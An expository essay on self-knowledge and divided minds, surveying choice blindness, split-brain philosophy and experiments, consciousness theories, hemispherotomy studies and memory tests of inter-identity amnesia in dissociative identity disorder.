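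In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even when those who later said they had suspected something were counted. One participant explained that he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

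The researchers called this choice blindness. They later repeated the experiment in a supermarket with 180 shoppers, who tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked a favourite. When the shoppers tried their favourite again, the researchers secretly gave them the other one. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

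P.S. and the man who liked earrings both explained a choice using what was in front of them. P.S.'s left hemisphere had no access to the snow scene because the connecting fibres had been cut, whereas the other man had seen both women and lost track of which one he preferred. He may also have been telling the truth about the photograph in his hand, if he liked the earrings once he noticed them. Detection rates therefore measure how well people remember a choice, how willing they are to contradict an experimenter, and how well they know their own reasons.

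### Do people interpret their own minds?

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people always know their own thoughts by interpretation. He holds that we use the same mental system to understand ourselves as to understand others. That system can draw on what we see, hear and feel, including mental images and the words we say silently to ourselves, but it has no direct access to our beliefs, decisions or intentions and has to infer them. He thinks we don't notice these inferences because they are so quick.

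This theory predicts that misleading evidence will make people wrong about their own thoughts but as confident as when they are right. The case of P.S. and the choice blindness experiments both fit this prediction. Mead and Prinz would like the theory because it makes knowing oneself much like knowing someone else. But it doesn't imply that people learn the ability from others, because the system could be innate.

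Carruthers's critics accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but think people also have a more direct way of knowing their own thoughts and guess only when it fails. On that view, we would also expect P.S. to explain the shovel wrongly, because his left hemisphere had no direct access to a picture that only his right hemisphere had received. Carruthers replies that if guessing feels just like knowing, we have no good reason to believe in a second method, but two different processes can feel alike. P.S. explained the chicken correctly in the same answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether he inferred that reason or knew it directly.

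These experiments also can't show how often people are wrong about themselves. Researchers hid the real cause of a choice or switched its result, which seldom happens in everyday choices such as buying stockings to replace a pair with a hole. They also asked people for their reasons, not their experiences. A girl with a grazed knee can feel that it hurts without watching herself limp, and Carruthers agrees that we have more direct access to sensations than to our beliefs and decisions.

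The construction worker on the stairs is a harder case. He said he froze because he felt a wish to go down. Carruthers could reply that the man noticed he had stopped and inferred the wish. A report of the wish while he was still climbing would have been harder to explain this way, but he gave his explanation afterwards.

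## Does a split-brain patient have one mind or two?

In the early twentieth century the British psychologist William McDougall thought of a way to show that people have souls. He asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if McDougall ever became incurably ill, and predicted that his consciousness would remain whole. The German psychologist Gustav Fechner had predicted the opposite in 1860, because a worm cut in half becomes two worms. Schechter describes both predictions in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*.

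Sherrington never performed the operation, and it might not have settled the question. McDougall would probably have reported feeling the same as before, as most split-brain patients do. Fechner could have answered that the report came from the left hemisphere, which could not have noticed another consciousness in the right. Two researchers can agree about everything a patient says and does and still disagree about how many minds the patient has.

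### Nagel's five answers

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered five possible answers:

1. The patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere produces behaviour without any consciousness.
2. The patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere produces conscious experiences that don't belong to any mind.
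3. The patient has two minds, only one of which can talk.
4. The patient has one mind, which draws on both hemispheres but is badly integrated.
5. The patient has one mind in everyday life and two during experiments that send different information to each hemisphere.

Nagel rejected all these answers. The right hemisphere can follow instructions and find a spoon by touch, so he thought it too capable and too sensible to be an automaton or a source of stray experiences. Two minds seemed hard to reconcile with how well patients manage outside the laboratory. But a single mind would have to see two words at once without being able to put them together, and Nagel could not make sense of what that would be like. The last answer avoids both problems, but nothing in the patient's brain changes when she sits in front of a screen, so it is unclear where the second mind would come from.

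Thomas Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits split-brain patients, because we can count minds only when they are integrated to roughly the degree we expect, and these patients are integrated in some ways but not in others. He suspected that the unity of people with intact brains is also a matter of degree.

Nagel's case against two minds is the weakest step in his argument. Two people can coordinate to carry a sofa, and two minds that shared a body and a past would have far more practice at coordinating. Most later philosophers have tried to defend one of the answers he rejected.

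### One stream that changes sides

In one of Sperry's experiments, a patient saw the word "key" on her left and "ring" on her right. She said she had seen "ring". Her left hand, feeling for the matching object out of sight, passed over a ring and a keyring and picked a key. Nothing she said or did suggested that she had experienced "key" and "ring" together.

Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, concludes that if such a patient is a single subject, her experiences of the two words are not unified. One objection is that she saw "key" unconsciously, like someone with blindsight. Lövgren replies with the case of a thirsty blindsight patient who could say where an object was but didn't reach for it, even though it was a glass of water. The split-brain patient, by contrast, had to understand the word, work out what a key would feel like and search for one. That makes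 it less likely, though still possible, that she processed the word entirely unconsciously.

Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, instead proposes a switch model, in which the patient has a single stream of consciousness that moves between the hemispheres. She experiences "ring" while the left hemisphere supports the stream and "key" while the right one does. Since she never has both experiences at once, they can't be disunified.

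Bayne gave up his earlier comparison between split-brain patients and Sperling's viewers partly because the viewers said they had seen more letters than they could name, whereas the patients don't say they saw more than they can report.

He also argues against two separate streams because patients' abilities don't divide neatly in two. One patient, NG, could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on her right, but not the other way round. She could also combine some information from the two sides of her view but couldn't name things on the left, while LB could name things on the left but couldn't combine them with things on the right.

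A defender of two streams could answer that some information reaches both hemispheres, and each has its own experience of it. Bayne objects that one subject can't have two identical experiences at the same time, because nothing in how they felt would tell them apart. This objection works only if both streams belong to one subject, as he assumes. If there are two subjects, they can have identical experiences at the same time, just as two people can when they hear the same song.

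The switch model has mixed support. Marta Kutas and colleagues recorded an electrical brain response that may accompany conscious recognition of a target. In split-brain patients, it was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once than when one appeared alone, as we might expect if a single stream of consciousness had to deal with both. But the speed at which patients search displays that span both sides suggests that both hemispheres can do demanding work at the same time. Bayne could reply that the searching is unconscious until a hemisphere finds the target. A better test would look for signs of consciousness that appear in one hemisphere as they disappear from the other.

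### Partly shared consciousness

The philosopher Michael Lockwood suggested that a patient's experiences might be only partly unified. Emotions spread between the hemispheres, so if the woman who saw "key" and "ring" was nervous about the test, she might feel the very same nervousness while seeing each word, without seeing the two words together.

Bayne grants that a partly unified mind fits the data better than two completely separate streams do, but he objects that the idea may not make sense. We can understand the claim that being a bat is like something, even though we can't imagine what it is like. He thinks we can't understand the same claim about a partly unified mind, because if two experiences are each felt together with a third, they must be felt together with each other. Lockwood himself had doubts about the idea.

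Some relations do carry over in this way. If Ann is as tall as Ben, and Ben is as tall as Carla, then Ann is as tall as Carla. Others don't. For example, Ben may be able to hear both women when they can't hear each other. People decide which kind of relation phenomenal unity is by examining their own experience, and nearly everyone who has done so had connected hemispheres. In a dissertation on this intuition, Salisbury (2023) questions whether people can infer how all consciousness must be from how their own experience seems.

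Even if partial unity is possible, it would be hard to detect, because a nervous patient might instead have two subjects, each with its own nervousness, like two passengers frightened by the same turbulence. The patient's hands would sweat and the answers would be the same in either case.

### Schechter's two thinkers

Schechter starts from three claims that can't all be true:

- A split-brain patient has two minds.
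- A split-brain patient is one person.
- Every person has exactly one mind.

Philosophers have usually given up one of the first two. Schechter keeps both and makes an exception to the third.

Schechter's argument for two minds, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, begins with the claim that a mental state is a perception or a belief largely because of what it causes. Seeing rain, for example, makes people believe that it is raining. Beliefs also lead to perceptions, but usually through action. A woman who believes her hairbrush is under the bed looks there and then sees it. Schechter calls an interaction between mental states indirect if it passes through action and perception, as this one does, and direct if it doesn't. In her view, thinking depends on direct interactions.

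A person with an intact brain who sees the word "key" directly forms the belief that the word was "key" and can say so. When a split-brain patient's right hemisphere receives the word, no such belief forms in the left. She can say "key" only after her left hand has picked out a key and she has looked at it. She learns what her right hemisphere saw by watching her own behavior, much as she would learn what a stranger saw.

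Schechter concludes that the patient contains two thinkers, which she calls R and L. R is the whole patient except the left hemisphere, and L is the whole patient except the right, so they share the brainstem and nearly all of the body. Defining them this way, rather than as hemispheres alone, makes it easier to believe that each can think, because some people live with only one hemisphere after surgeons have removed the other.

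The philosopher Luke Roelofs pointed out that the distinction between direct and indirect interaction isn't sharp. People may recognise their own fear partly by noticing a pounding heart, which makes the interaction indirect, but nobody concludes that a frightened person has two minds. Schechter agrees that indirect interaction is common within a single mind. There are two minds only if each system can perceive, want and decide by itself, and its states generally can't affect the other's in the usual direct ways. The part of a mind that detects a heartbeat can't perceive, want and decide by itself, so it isn't a thinker.

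The deep pathways that surgeons leave intact are a bigger problem for Schechter. She admits that R and L are not entirely separate, but denies that much direct interaction remains. Her answer depends on how Pinto's patients managed to describe pictures on their left. Cross-cueing would be compatible with two minds, but if detailed information passed through the brainstem, that would weaken the case for them.

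Schechter also applies her conclusion to only some people who have had the surgery. She thinks P.S., JW and LB each had two minds, though LB's were less separate, and that N.G. probably had one. By her standard, BT should also count as having one, because his remaining centimetre of fibres seems to keep his hemispheres in full communication.

Some philosophers would reject this way of counting on the grounds that a thinker is a living human animal, which makes a split-brain patient one thinker however little her hemispheres communicate. Others would say only that she is unified in some ways and divided in others. Schechter objects that, although the patient may seem to be slowly discovering the contents of her own mind, the word she is trying to find is already available to another system that can recognise it and act on it. That is a good reason to describe her as having two centres of thought,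 though a critic could accept this description and still see no need to call them two minds.

### Why two thinkers might be one person

If R and L are different thinkers, it is odd that they don't notice each other. Schechter asks how out of control people would have to feel before they suspected that someone else was using their body. Someone who keeps quitting a drug and relapsing wonders what is wrong with her and doesn't suspect a second person. Split-brain patients can also blame their years of seizures and their brain operation for actions they didn't intend.

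In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter gives a more basic reason. A girl running along a path can tell herself apart from her father because she feels her own legs from the inside and moves them just by intending to, but can't feel or move his that way. R and L can each tell the patient apart from everyone else in this way, but they can't tell themselves apart from each other, because the body that R feels and moves is also L's.

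As a result, R can't feel shy in front of L, any more than a woman can feel shy in front of her own left hand. They also can't resent each other or make each other promises. Schechter thinks that being a person requires the ability to think of oneself as the object of other people's thoughts. Unlike two persons, R and L can't each think of themselves as the object of the other's thoughts, so she concludes that together they make up one person.

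This makes personhood partly social. The number of persons depends on how many thinkers a body has and on how they can relate to each other. Other people's beliefs alone don't determine it. If the patient's family started greeting R and L separately, the two would still share one body and have no immediate way of telling which of them had raised its arm.

An opponent might say that failing to notice someone doesn't make that person part of you. If two strangers wrote in the same diary, each convinced of having written every entry, they would still be two people. Schechter can answer that the strangers have separate bodies, so they could discover their mistake by comparing where they were and what they did. R and L share a body, so they are unaware of their mistake and also unable to discover it.

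But Schechter allows that R and L could, in theory, distinguish themselves from each other. Roelofs wondered whether a patient who read her book might start looking for someone else's influence in her own left hand, and then wonder which of the two she was. If L learned to say "R did that", and R learned to spell out replies, people might reasonably begin to treat them as two persons. William van Wagenen, who performed the first split-brain operations on people, had a patient who briefly spoke of herself in the third person, although there is no sign that a second speaker answered. If patients could become two persons by learning to talk this way, personhood would be more social than Schechter's argument about the body suggests.

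Counting persons also doesn't tell us how many beings can suffer. If a patient's left hand stole something without L's knowledge, Schechter's conclusion implies that a court would have one accountable person to punish. But if there are two subjects, the punishment would also hurt L, which hadn't chosen to steal.

The Canadian conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are almost the reverse of a split-brain patient. Their brains are joined at the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. Schechter cites suggestive evidence that when Krista closes her eyes, she can see what Tatiana is looking at. Krista's experience may depend on Tatiana's, or both twins may receive signals from Tatiana's eyes. Schechter thinks we can count the twins as two thinkers without knowing which is true, and they live as two people.

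So two minds can have some direct connection without being one mind, and two disconnected hemispheres may not be two persons. But the comparison can't show how much of this is due to other people, because R and L differ from the twins in three ways at once. Each twin has her own face, two connected hemispheres, and a name her family has called her by all her life.

### What theories of consciousness predict

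Three scientific theories of consciousness give different answers about split-brain patients. Integrated information theory gives the most definite answer. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi compares a brain with a digital camera. The camera's sensor can be in an enormous number of states, but cutting it into a million separate light detectors would not change how any of them worked. Tononi thinks that consciousness requires parts that affect one another.

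To measure this, imagine dividing a system into parts A and B, forcing A into every possible state, and seeing how many different responses this causes in B. That gives the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). Then do the same in the other direction and add the results. The system's integrated information, Φ, is the total across its weakest division:

Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Suppose that each hemisphere has a Φ of 50 and that the two together have a Φ of 80. The whole is more integrated than either part, so under the theory there is one subject. As a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the Φ of the whole falls. Once it drops below 50, each hemisphere is more integrated than the whole, and there are two subjects. Tononi's 2004 definition allowed subjects to overlap, so even a little information passing between the hemispheres might have left a third, barely conscious subject spanning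 both. Later versions rule this out by counting only the most integrated system.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch defended the theory at the March 2026 conference. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's abstracts, he says that at some point "severing a few axons" should turn one mind into two, and that BT shows how little connection is enough to maintain a single mind. He also thinks areas at the back of the cortex produce everyday experience, which would explain why BT's remaining fibres, also at the back, are so useful.

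BT's results fit this account, but they would fit almost any theory in which communication keeps a mind unified. Nobody has measured Φ for his whole brain, and researchers infer from his test performance that he has one mind. Evidence for the theory's most unusual claim, that one subject suddenly becomes two, would have to come from people with even fewer fibres. If their abilities declined gradually, supporters would need to explain how anyone could detect the sudden change.

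De Haan and colleagues point out that global workspace theory also seems to imply two conscious agents, because each hemisphere has frontal areas that could broadcast information throughout that hemisphere. But the theory isn't very explicit about split brains, and it would need a criterion for how much information the hemispheres could still share before their two workspaces counted as one.

Recurrent processing theory points towards one mind, because it allows a person to have conscious experiences that the brain hasn't combined. When people with intact brains track moving objects on both sides of a screen, each hemisphere independently follows the objects on the opposite side, yet people seem to see them all. If experience can be unified when processing isn't, a split-brain patient might experience both sides but be unable to report them together.

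The tracking experiments show that a single subject can process objects separately in each hemisphere, but they don't explain why there is only one subject. Two people sitting side by side also process objects separately. Recurrent processing theory needs something other than integrated information to explain why the two hemispheres belong to one subject while the two people are separate subjects.

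### A test with four choices

De Haan and colleagues propose testing whether the two hemispheres make independent decisions. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, such as playing tennis for one option and walking through a house for another. Researchers would then use a scanner to try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Because the patient wouldn't have to speak or point, the hemispheres could answer at the same time without competing for control of the body.

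If the hemispheres choose independently and at random, they will match about a quarter of the time, or in about 5 of 20 trials. The probability of exactly *k* matches is

C(20, *k*) × (1/4)^*k* × (3/4)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* trials out of 20. Adding up the results for 10 to 20 matches gives about 0.014. In other words, two hemispheres choosing at random would match 10 or more times in only about 1.4% of such experiments.

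That would be good evidence against random, independent choices, but two minds might not choose at random. R and L grew up as one child, with the same favourite colours and the same lucky number. Suppose each chooses the same favourite option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The chance of a match on any trial is then

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

so they should match in about 10.4 of 20 trials without communicating at all.

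A score of 10 might come from two minds with one upbringing or from one mind and an unreliable scanner. If the patient makes one choice, but the scanner reads each hemisphere correctly only 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other options, the calculation is the same and the readings would again match in about 10.4 trials.

Researchers could control for the shared habits by checking whether the hemispheres' choices match more often on the same trial than on different trials. A joint decision should produce more matches on the same trial, whereas a favourite option would produce equally many in both cases. They could measure the scanner's accuracy by telling the patient which option to imagine. Even then, matches might come from cross-cueing or deep pathways. Reliable readings that showed the hemispheres often choosing differently would be more informative, because it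 is hard to see how one mind could freely choose tennis and the house at once.

### Hemispheres cut off from everything

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The isolated cortex can't control the body and receives no information from the senses except, in some patients, smell. The patient can't tell whether it has experiences, and no one else can find out by asking.

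Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined electrical recordings from ten awake children. Surgery had isolated an entire hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Between about six months and three years after surgery, the isolated cortex produced prominent slow waves, while activity on the connected side looked like that of wakefulness.

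The researchers also measured how steeply the signal's strength fell as its frequency increased. The drop is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. When they compared the isolated cortex with recordings from 44 healthy children, it resembled deep sleep more than wakefulness. But its slow waves were weaker and longer than in natural sleep, and it lacked the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce.

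Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional evidence that awareness is absent or reduced. People woken from this kind of sleep often report no experience, but some report dreams. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes might also miss a small, more active area.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, used brain scans instead. The default-mode network is a group of areas that become more active when people remember, look ahead or daydream. Of 26 people who had had a hemispherotomy, eight had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. As a group, these hemispheres kept the network's usual pattern of areas whose activity rises and falls together. They had partly lost the tendency for some other areas to become less active when the network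 becomes more active. In two patients scanned before and after surgery, the single network had split into two, one confined to each hemisphere.

Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and think any consciousness in the isolated hemispheres may be reduced. But the network may not even be necessary. Colombo and colleagues note that it can persist in sleep and under anaesthesia, and that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences.

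The two studies don't contradict each other. They involved different patients, and a sleeping brain can have both slow waves and a default-mode network. Both teams suggest a better test, which is to stimulate the isolated cortex and measure how complex its response is. But researchers developed that measure largely with people who could say whether they had been conscious, and it may not work the same way in cortex with no connection to a body.

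These hemispheres are a poor guide to the two halves of a split brain, which keep their connections to the senses and the brainstem. They are more relevant to whether consciousness requires other people. One of the eight that Bauer and colleagues analysed belonged to a girl who had surgery before her first birthday and was scanned at sixteen. If that hemisphere had experiences at the time of the scan, it had them after about fifteen years without hearing a word or seeing a face. But the study reports a group average, so it doesn't show whether her hemisphere had kept the network. The other seven people had surgery between the ages of 7 and 49.

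## Are the identities in dissociative identity disorder separate minds?

Some people who have never had brain surgery also seem to live as several individuals. A psychotherapy patient called Rebecca once spent much of a session hiding on the floor behind her chair, after apparently trying to fight off someone who was hurting her. Later that day she phoned to apologise for missing the session, saying she had reached the hospital but had felt too upset to go in. When her therapist, Phil Mollon, told her that she had been there, she thought he must be lying and couldn't understand why he would. Huntjens (2003) quotes the case as an example of dissociative identity disorder (DID) in *Apparent Amnesia*, a doctoral thesis on memory in patients with the disorder.

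### Several identities in an undivided brain

Dissociation is a disruption of the normal integration of memory, identity, perception or control of action. It can involve several identities, but some people only feel detached from themselves or can't recall parts of a traumatic event. Doctors diagnose dissociative identity disorder when two or more distinct identity states repeatedly take control of what a person does. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, also requires gaps in memory beyond ordinary forgetting. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, treats such gaps as typical but not essential, according to the critical review *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026).

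An alternate identity may have its own name, age, gender and tastes. Gillig, an American psychiatrist, describes a patient who appeared as Mary, Edith and "Baby". Nearly all patients report gaps in memory, during which another identity was in control. Another of Mollon's patients had an identity called Alicia, who looked out of the window one summer and asked what had happened to the snow, because she had last appeared in winter. Sometimes two identities each report knowing nothing of what the other does, and sometimes only one of them reports this.

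The diagnosis depends largely on what patients say, since the standard interviews don't require anyone to see a change of identity. Roepke and colleagues doubt that DID is a separate disorder. Most patients also meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, and many have borderline personality disorder, which involves an unstable self-image. Estimates of how common DID is also vary widely. Surveys put it at 1.3% of the general population, but it was the main diagnosis in only 0.045% of cases in German psychiatric and psychosomatic hospitals in 2023. These are good reasons to be cautious about the label, but they don't show that patients are making up the experience of being several people, whatever causes it.

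People often confuse DID with schizophrenia, whose name comes from the Greek for "split" and "mind". Patients with either condition may hear voices or feel that something else controls them. But schizophrenia doesn't involve alternate identities, and its symptoms often include disordered thinking, characteristic delusions and a loss of motivation or emotional expression.

DID also differs from a split brain in that every identity can use the whole brain, both hands and speech. The identities mostly take turns, whereas a split-brain patient's hemispheres can respond to different pictures at once. Identities may also know one another by name, argue and leave each other notes. Schechter's R and L can't do this, because neither can tell itself apart from the other. Thinking of another identity as "you" doesn't settle whether there are two thinkers, because a person can also call herself "you".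 If it were enough, alternate identities would have a better claim to be two persons than disconnected hemispheres would.

Memory offers the best test. If Rebecca's identities are separate minds, one shouldn't know what another has learned unless it has been told. The test can mislead in both directions. Two minds might share one store of memories, as two people can read the same diary, and a single mind can fail to recall when sober what it did when drunk. But since no surgical cut separates the identities, as it does the hemispheres of split-brain patients, a failure of memory between them is the closest thing to a disconnection syndrome that researchers could hope to find.

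### Teaching one identity and testing another

In *Memory, Amnesia, and Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Eich, Macaulay and colleagues (1997) tested nine patients. One identity studied some material, and then either the same identity or another one took the memory tests. Patients reported almost no memory of what another identity had studied.

The experiment also measured priming, an effect of earlier learning that doesn't require conscious memory. For example, someone who has recently seen a picture of an umbrella can more easily identify an umbrella from a few broken lines. This kind of priming was as strong between identities as within one. Patients were also given the first letters of words to complete. Someone who has just read "chalk" is more likely to turn "cha" into "chalk". But on this test, priming occurred only when the identity completing the words had also studied them.

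So some information reached the other identity, but perhaps not all. Huntjens objects that the reported amnesia shows only what patients experience. The experimenters told an identity that another had learned something and asked her to retrieve it. If she said she couldn't, she might have been unable to, or might have assumed she was and not tried.

Huntjens and colleagues therefore designed tests that don't rely on patients' reports. Their main experiment, which they published in 2003, went as follows:

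1. One identity learns List A, which consists of eight vegetables, eight animals and eight flowers.
2. The patient switches to a second identity, who is asked what she knows about the session so far.
3. The second identity learns List B, with eight new vegetables, eight new animals and eight pieces of furniture.
4. A week later, without warning, the second identity sees all the words from both lists mixed with new ones, and says which she recognises.

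Learning one set of vegetables usually makes another set harder to recall, because people mix the two up, but it doesn't make furniture harder to recall. If the second identity has no access to List A, she should recall the new vegetables and animals as easily as the furniture. A week later, she should recognise her own words but hardly any of the others.

The experiment included 31 patients, 25 ordinary controls and 25 people pretending to have DID. Twenty-one of the patients said their second identity knew nothing about the first list, but their recall and recognition did not differ from those of the ordinary controls.

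Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, used a multiple-choice test to find out whether patients were faking. They compared 22 patients with simulators, ordinary controls and people who had never seen the material and had to guess. Anyone who picks the right answer much less often than a guesser must have some idea which answer to avoid. The patients' choices showed that they were using knowledge of the right answers. But they didn't choose among the wrong answers as the simulators did, so the researchers concluded that the patients had no thought-out plan to deceive and suggested that they were mistaken about their own memories.

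Some of these results might still come from memory that works without awareness, like the priming in Eich's experiment. In 2008 Lauren Kong, John Allen and Elizabeth Glisky tried to reduce this possibility by having one identity hear the words and another judge them in print, so that a vague sense that a word looked familiar would help less. Memory again transferred between identities, and the seven patients were no better than the 34 controls at keeping the two sets of words apart.

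### Another identity's favourite food

Lists of vegetables may be too unimportant for one identity to keep from another. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested memory of facts about patients' own lives instead. Each patient chose one identity who remembered a traumatic past and one who didn't. Both identities answered questions on topics such as their best friends, primary school, hobby and favourite food, and they gave different answers.

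Two weeks later, the identity who reported no traumatic past memorised three new words, such as "pancakes". Words then appeared on a screen, and she had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for those three and "no" for everything else. The other words included her own details, details from the other identity, and words unrelated to either. People tend to hesitate before rejecting a word that means something to them.

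The 27 ordinary controls took an average of 449 milliseconds to reject irrelevant words and 480 to reject details about themselves. The nine patients in the analysis averaged 462 milliseconds for irrelevant words, 491 for their own details and 487 for the other identity's. The patients had rated the other identity's details as no more relevant to them than the irrelevant words, yet they took almost as long to reject those details as their own.

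The sample of nine patients was very small. Their responses to their own details and to irrelevant words didn't differ significantly (p = 0.10), though the more important comparison, between the other identity's details and irrelevant words, did show a significant difference (p = 0.02). The test also concerned facts, and an identity could learn another's taste in music from the records on the shelf without remembering any of her experiences. The identities would then know more about each other than they claimed, but this wouldn't show that they remembered each other's experiences.

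Twenty-three amateur actors also took the test while pretending to have DID. The researchers explained how it worked and told them to reject the other identity's details at normal speed. They still took 26 milliseconds longer over those details than over irrelevant words, the same delay as the patients. The test can therefore detect knowledge that people are trying to hide, but it can't distinguish them from people who sincerely don't realise they have it.

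### A memory that feels like someone else's

A woman who says "I don't remember that" may be unable to retrieve the memory even with help. Or she may retrieve it without feeling that the event belongs to her past, much as an adult can picture a childhood accident that her parents have often described.

Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, came closer to this distinction by testing patients' memory of things they had done. In one identity, a patient might silence her phone, put it by a pot plant and draw coloured shapes. After switching, she might trace a dog, fill cups with water, fold a paper pointer and point it at photographs of celebrities. The first identity then had to recall both sets of tasks, and later judged sentences about what had happened. Some comparison participants did both sets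 of tasks, and others did only one.

| Group | Recalled from first set | Recalled from second set | Recognised from first set | Recognised from second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29% | 13% | 79% | 38% |
| Simulators | 42% | 0% | 92% | 3% |
| Did only the first set | 67% | 3% | 89% | 10% |
| Did both sets | 68% | 77% | 93% | 95% |

The patients recognised far more of the second set than people who had never done it, and far less than people who had done both. They accepted only 3% or 4% of false sentences, so they weren't guessing. The simulators exaggerated their ignorance and admitted to recognising almost nothing. The patients' results fit neither complete amnesia nor the simulators' kind of faking, but they don't rule out partial amnesia.

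In a companion experiment, participants imagined themselves in two short stories, one set at home and one in a park. Patients recognised 67% of the first identity's story and 35% of the other's. In November 2026, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues corrected the standard deviation of the 35% figure from 18 to 36 percentage points. With such a wide spread among only 12 patients, some probably recognised almost none of the other identity's story and others most of it, so a single explanation may not fit them all.

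When participants recognised a sentence, they also said whether they remembered the event or just knew that it had happened. Patients gave far fewer "remember" answers for the other identity's story than for their own, while the number of "know" answers didn't differ significantly. We would expect this if the other identity's memories were available but didn't feel like the patient's own. It could also mean the memories were weaker, since people often know that something happened after forgetting the details.

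Marsh and colleagues suggest that beliefs can interfere with remembering in two ways. Someone who is convinced that she can't know what another identity did may not search her memory, or she may find a memory and attribute it to the other identity. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) adds that patients may fear losing control if they remember. On this view, the patient is sincere and her memory works, but her beliefs about it are false.

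A single mind's memory can also vary with its circumstances. In one experiment, members of a diving club learned lists of words on the shore or under water, and recalled them better in the place where they had learned them. Moods and drugs can have similar effects. Huntjens gives the example of an alcoholic who has to get drunk to remember where he hid a bottle. If one identity is usually frightened and another calm, each might more easily remember events that happened in her usual mood.

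But hints usually reduce forgetting caused by mood, so it should be much milder when people only have to recognise something. The patients in the experiment with the pot plant recalled a little less than half as much of the second set as of the first, and recognised about half as much. The hints helped with both sets but did little to narrow the gap. Mistaken beliefs explain this better than mood does, because a patient who is convinced that she wasn't there will also say she doesn't recognise a sentence about what happened.

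If beliefs are responsible, the amnesia should shrink when a test doesn't ask patients what they remember, and it often does. *Transfer of episodic self-referential memory across amnesic identities in dissociative identity disorder* (2018) describes an experiment with many of the same participants, which measured how easily they grouped statements about their experiences with statements they knew to be true. This time the other identity's memories did transfer. In Eich's experiment, the amnesia persisted on the word-beginnings test even though it didn't ask for memories either, but that study had few patients and no simulators.

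*Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024) tested 14 patients while they were in an identity that avoided thinking about their trauma. They reacted as quickly to trauma-related words supplied by another of their identities as to words from the identity being tested, and faster than to trauma-related words that had nothing to do with them. They also showed more activity in frontal and parietal brain areas, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental control. The researchers propose replacing the term "inter-identity amnesia" with "inter-identity avoidance". The reaction times are good evidence that the patients recognised the words, but the case for avoidance is weaker because the same brain areas become active during many kinds of mental effort.

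Specialists still disagree about how to combine these results. Beker and colleagues published a statistical summary of the research in 2024, and McNally and Huntjens (2025) responded with *Does meta-analytic evidence support inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder?*, a commentary that includes a corrected analysis.

The experiments also leave out some of the most relevant patients. Participants had to switch identities on request and keep the others from interfering. Of the 19 people whom Marsh and colleagues recruited, three couldn't switch, and others had a third identity interfere. Patients who can call up an identity when a researcher asks may be less divided than those who can't, so these experiments might well miss a truly separate identity if one exists.

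### Heartbeat, blood flow and sight

Identities can also differ in ways that are harder to explain by what patients choose to say. In 2003 Antje Reinders and colleagues scanned 11 women with DID while they listened to recordings about their own lives, one neutral and one traumatic. Each woman heard both recordings in a neutral identity, who didn't regard the trauma as hers, and in an identity who did. Blood flow differed between the identities in several brain areas, including the medial prefrontal cortex, which is often active when people think about themselves. In a 2006 report, also on 11 patients, the traumatic recording raised heart rate and blood pressure more when the identity who claimed the memory was listening.

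Reinders holds that how patients consciously process knowledge of their trauma depends on which identity is in control. The recordings support this, but one mind could produce the same differences. A woman's pulse will be faster when she relives an assault than when she tells herself it happened to somebody else. Showing more than a change in attention or emotion would require a difference between identities that a change of attitude can't produce. These studies didn't test for such a difference, and whether people can imitate the recorded differences on purpose is a separate question. Bachrach and Huntjens point out that reviews have found no reliable biological marker of dissociation, and Roepke and colleagues note that many studies reuse the same small groups of patients.

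In 2015, Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel reported the most striking physical difference between identities, in a single German patient whom doctors had diagnosed as blind because of brain damage. After 15 years, she began to see again during psychotherapy, at first only in some of her identities. The researchers placed electrodes on her scalp and showed her changing patterns, which normally produce an electrical response in the visual areas of the brain. The response was normal when a sighted identity was in control and absent when a blind one was. She could switch between them within seconds.

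Damage to the visual areas couldn't come and go so quickly. Strasburger and Waldvogel think her brain blocked visual signals at an early stage, perhaps in the thalamus or the first visual area of the cortex. A simpler possibility is that she let her eyes go out of focus, which weakens this response in healthy people too. Bright flashes would be a better test because they don't need to be in focus.

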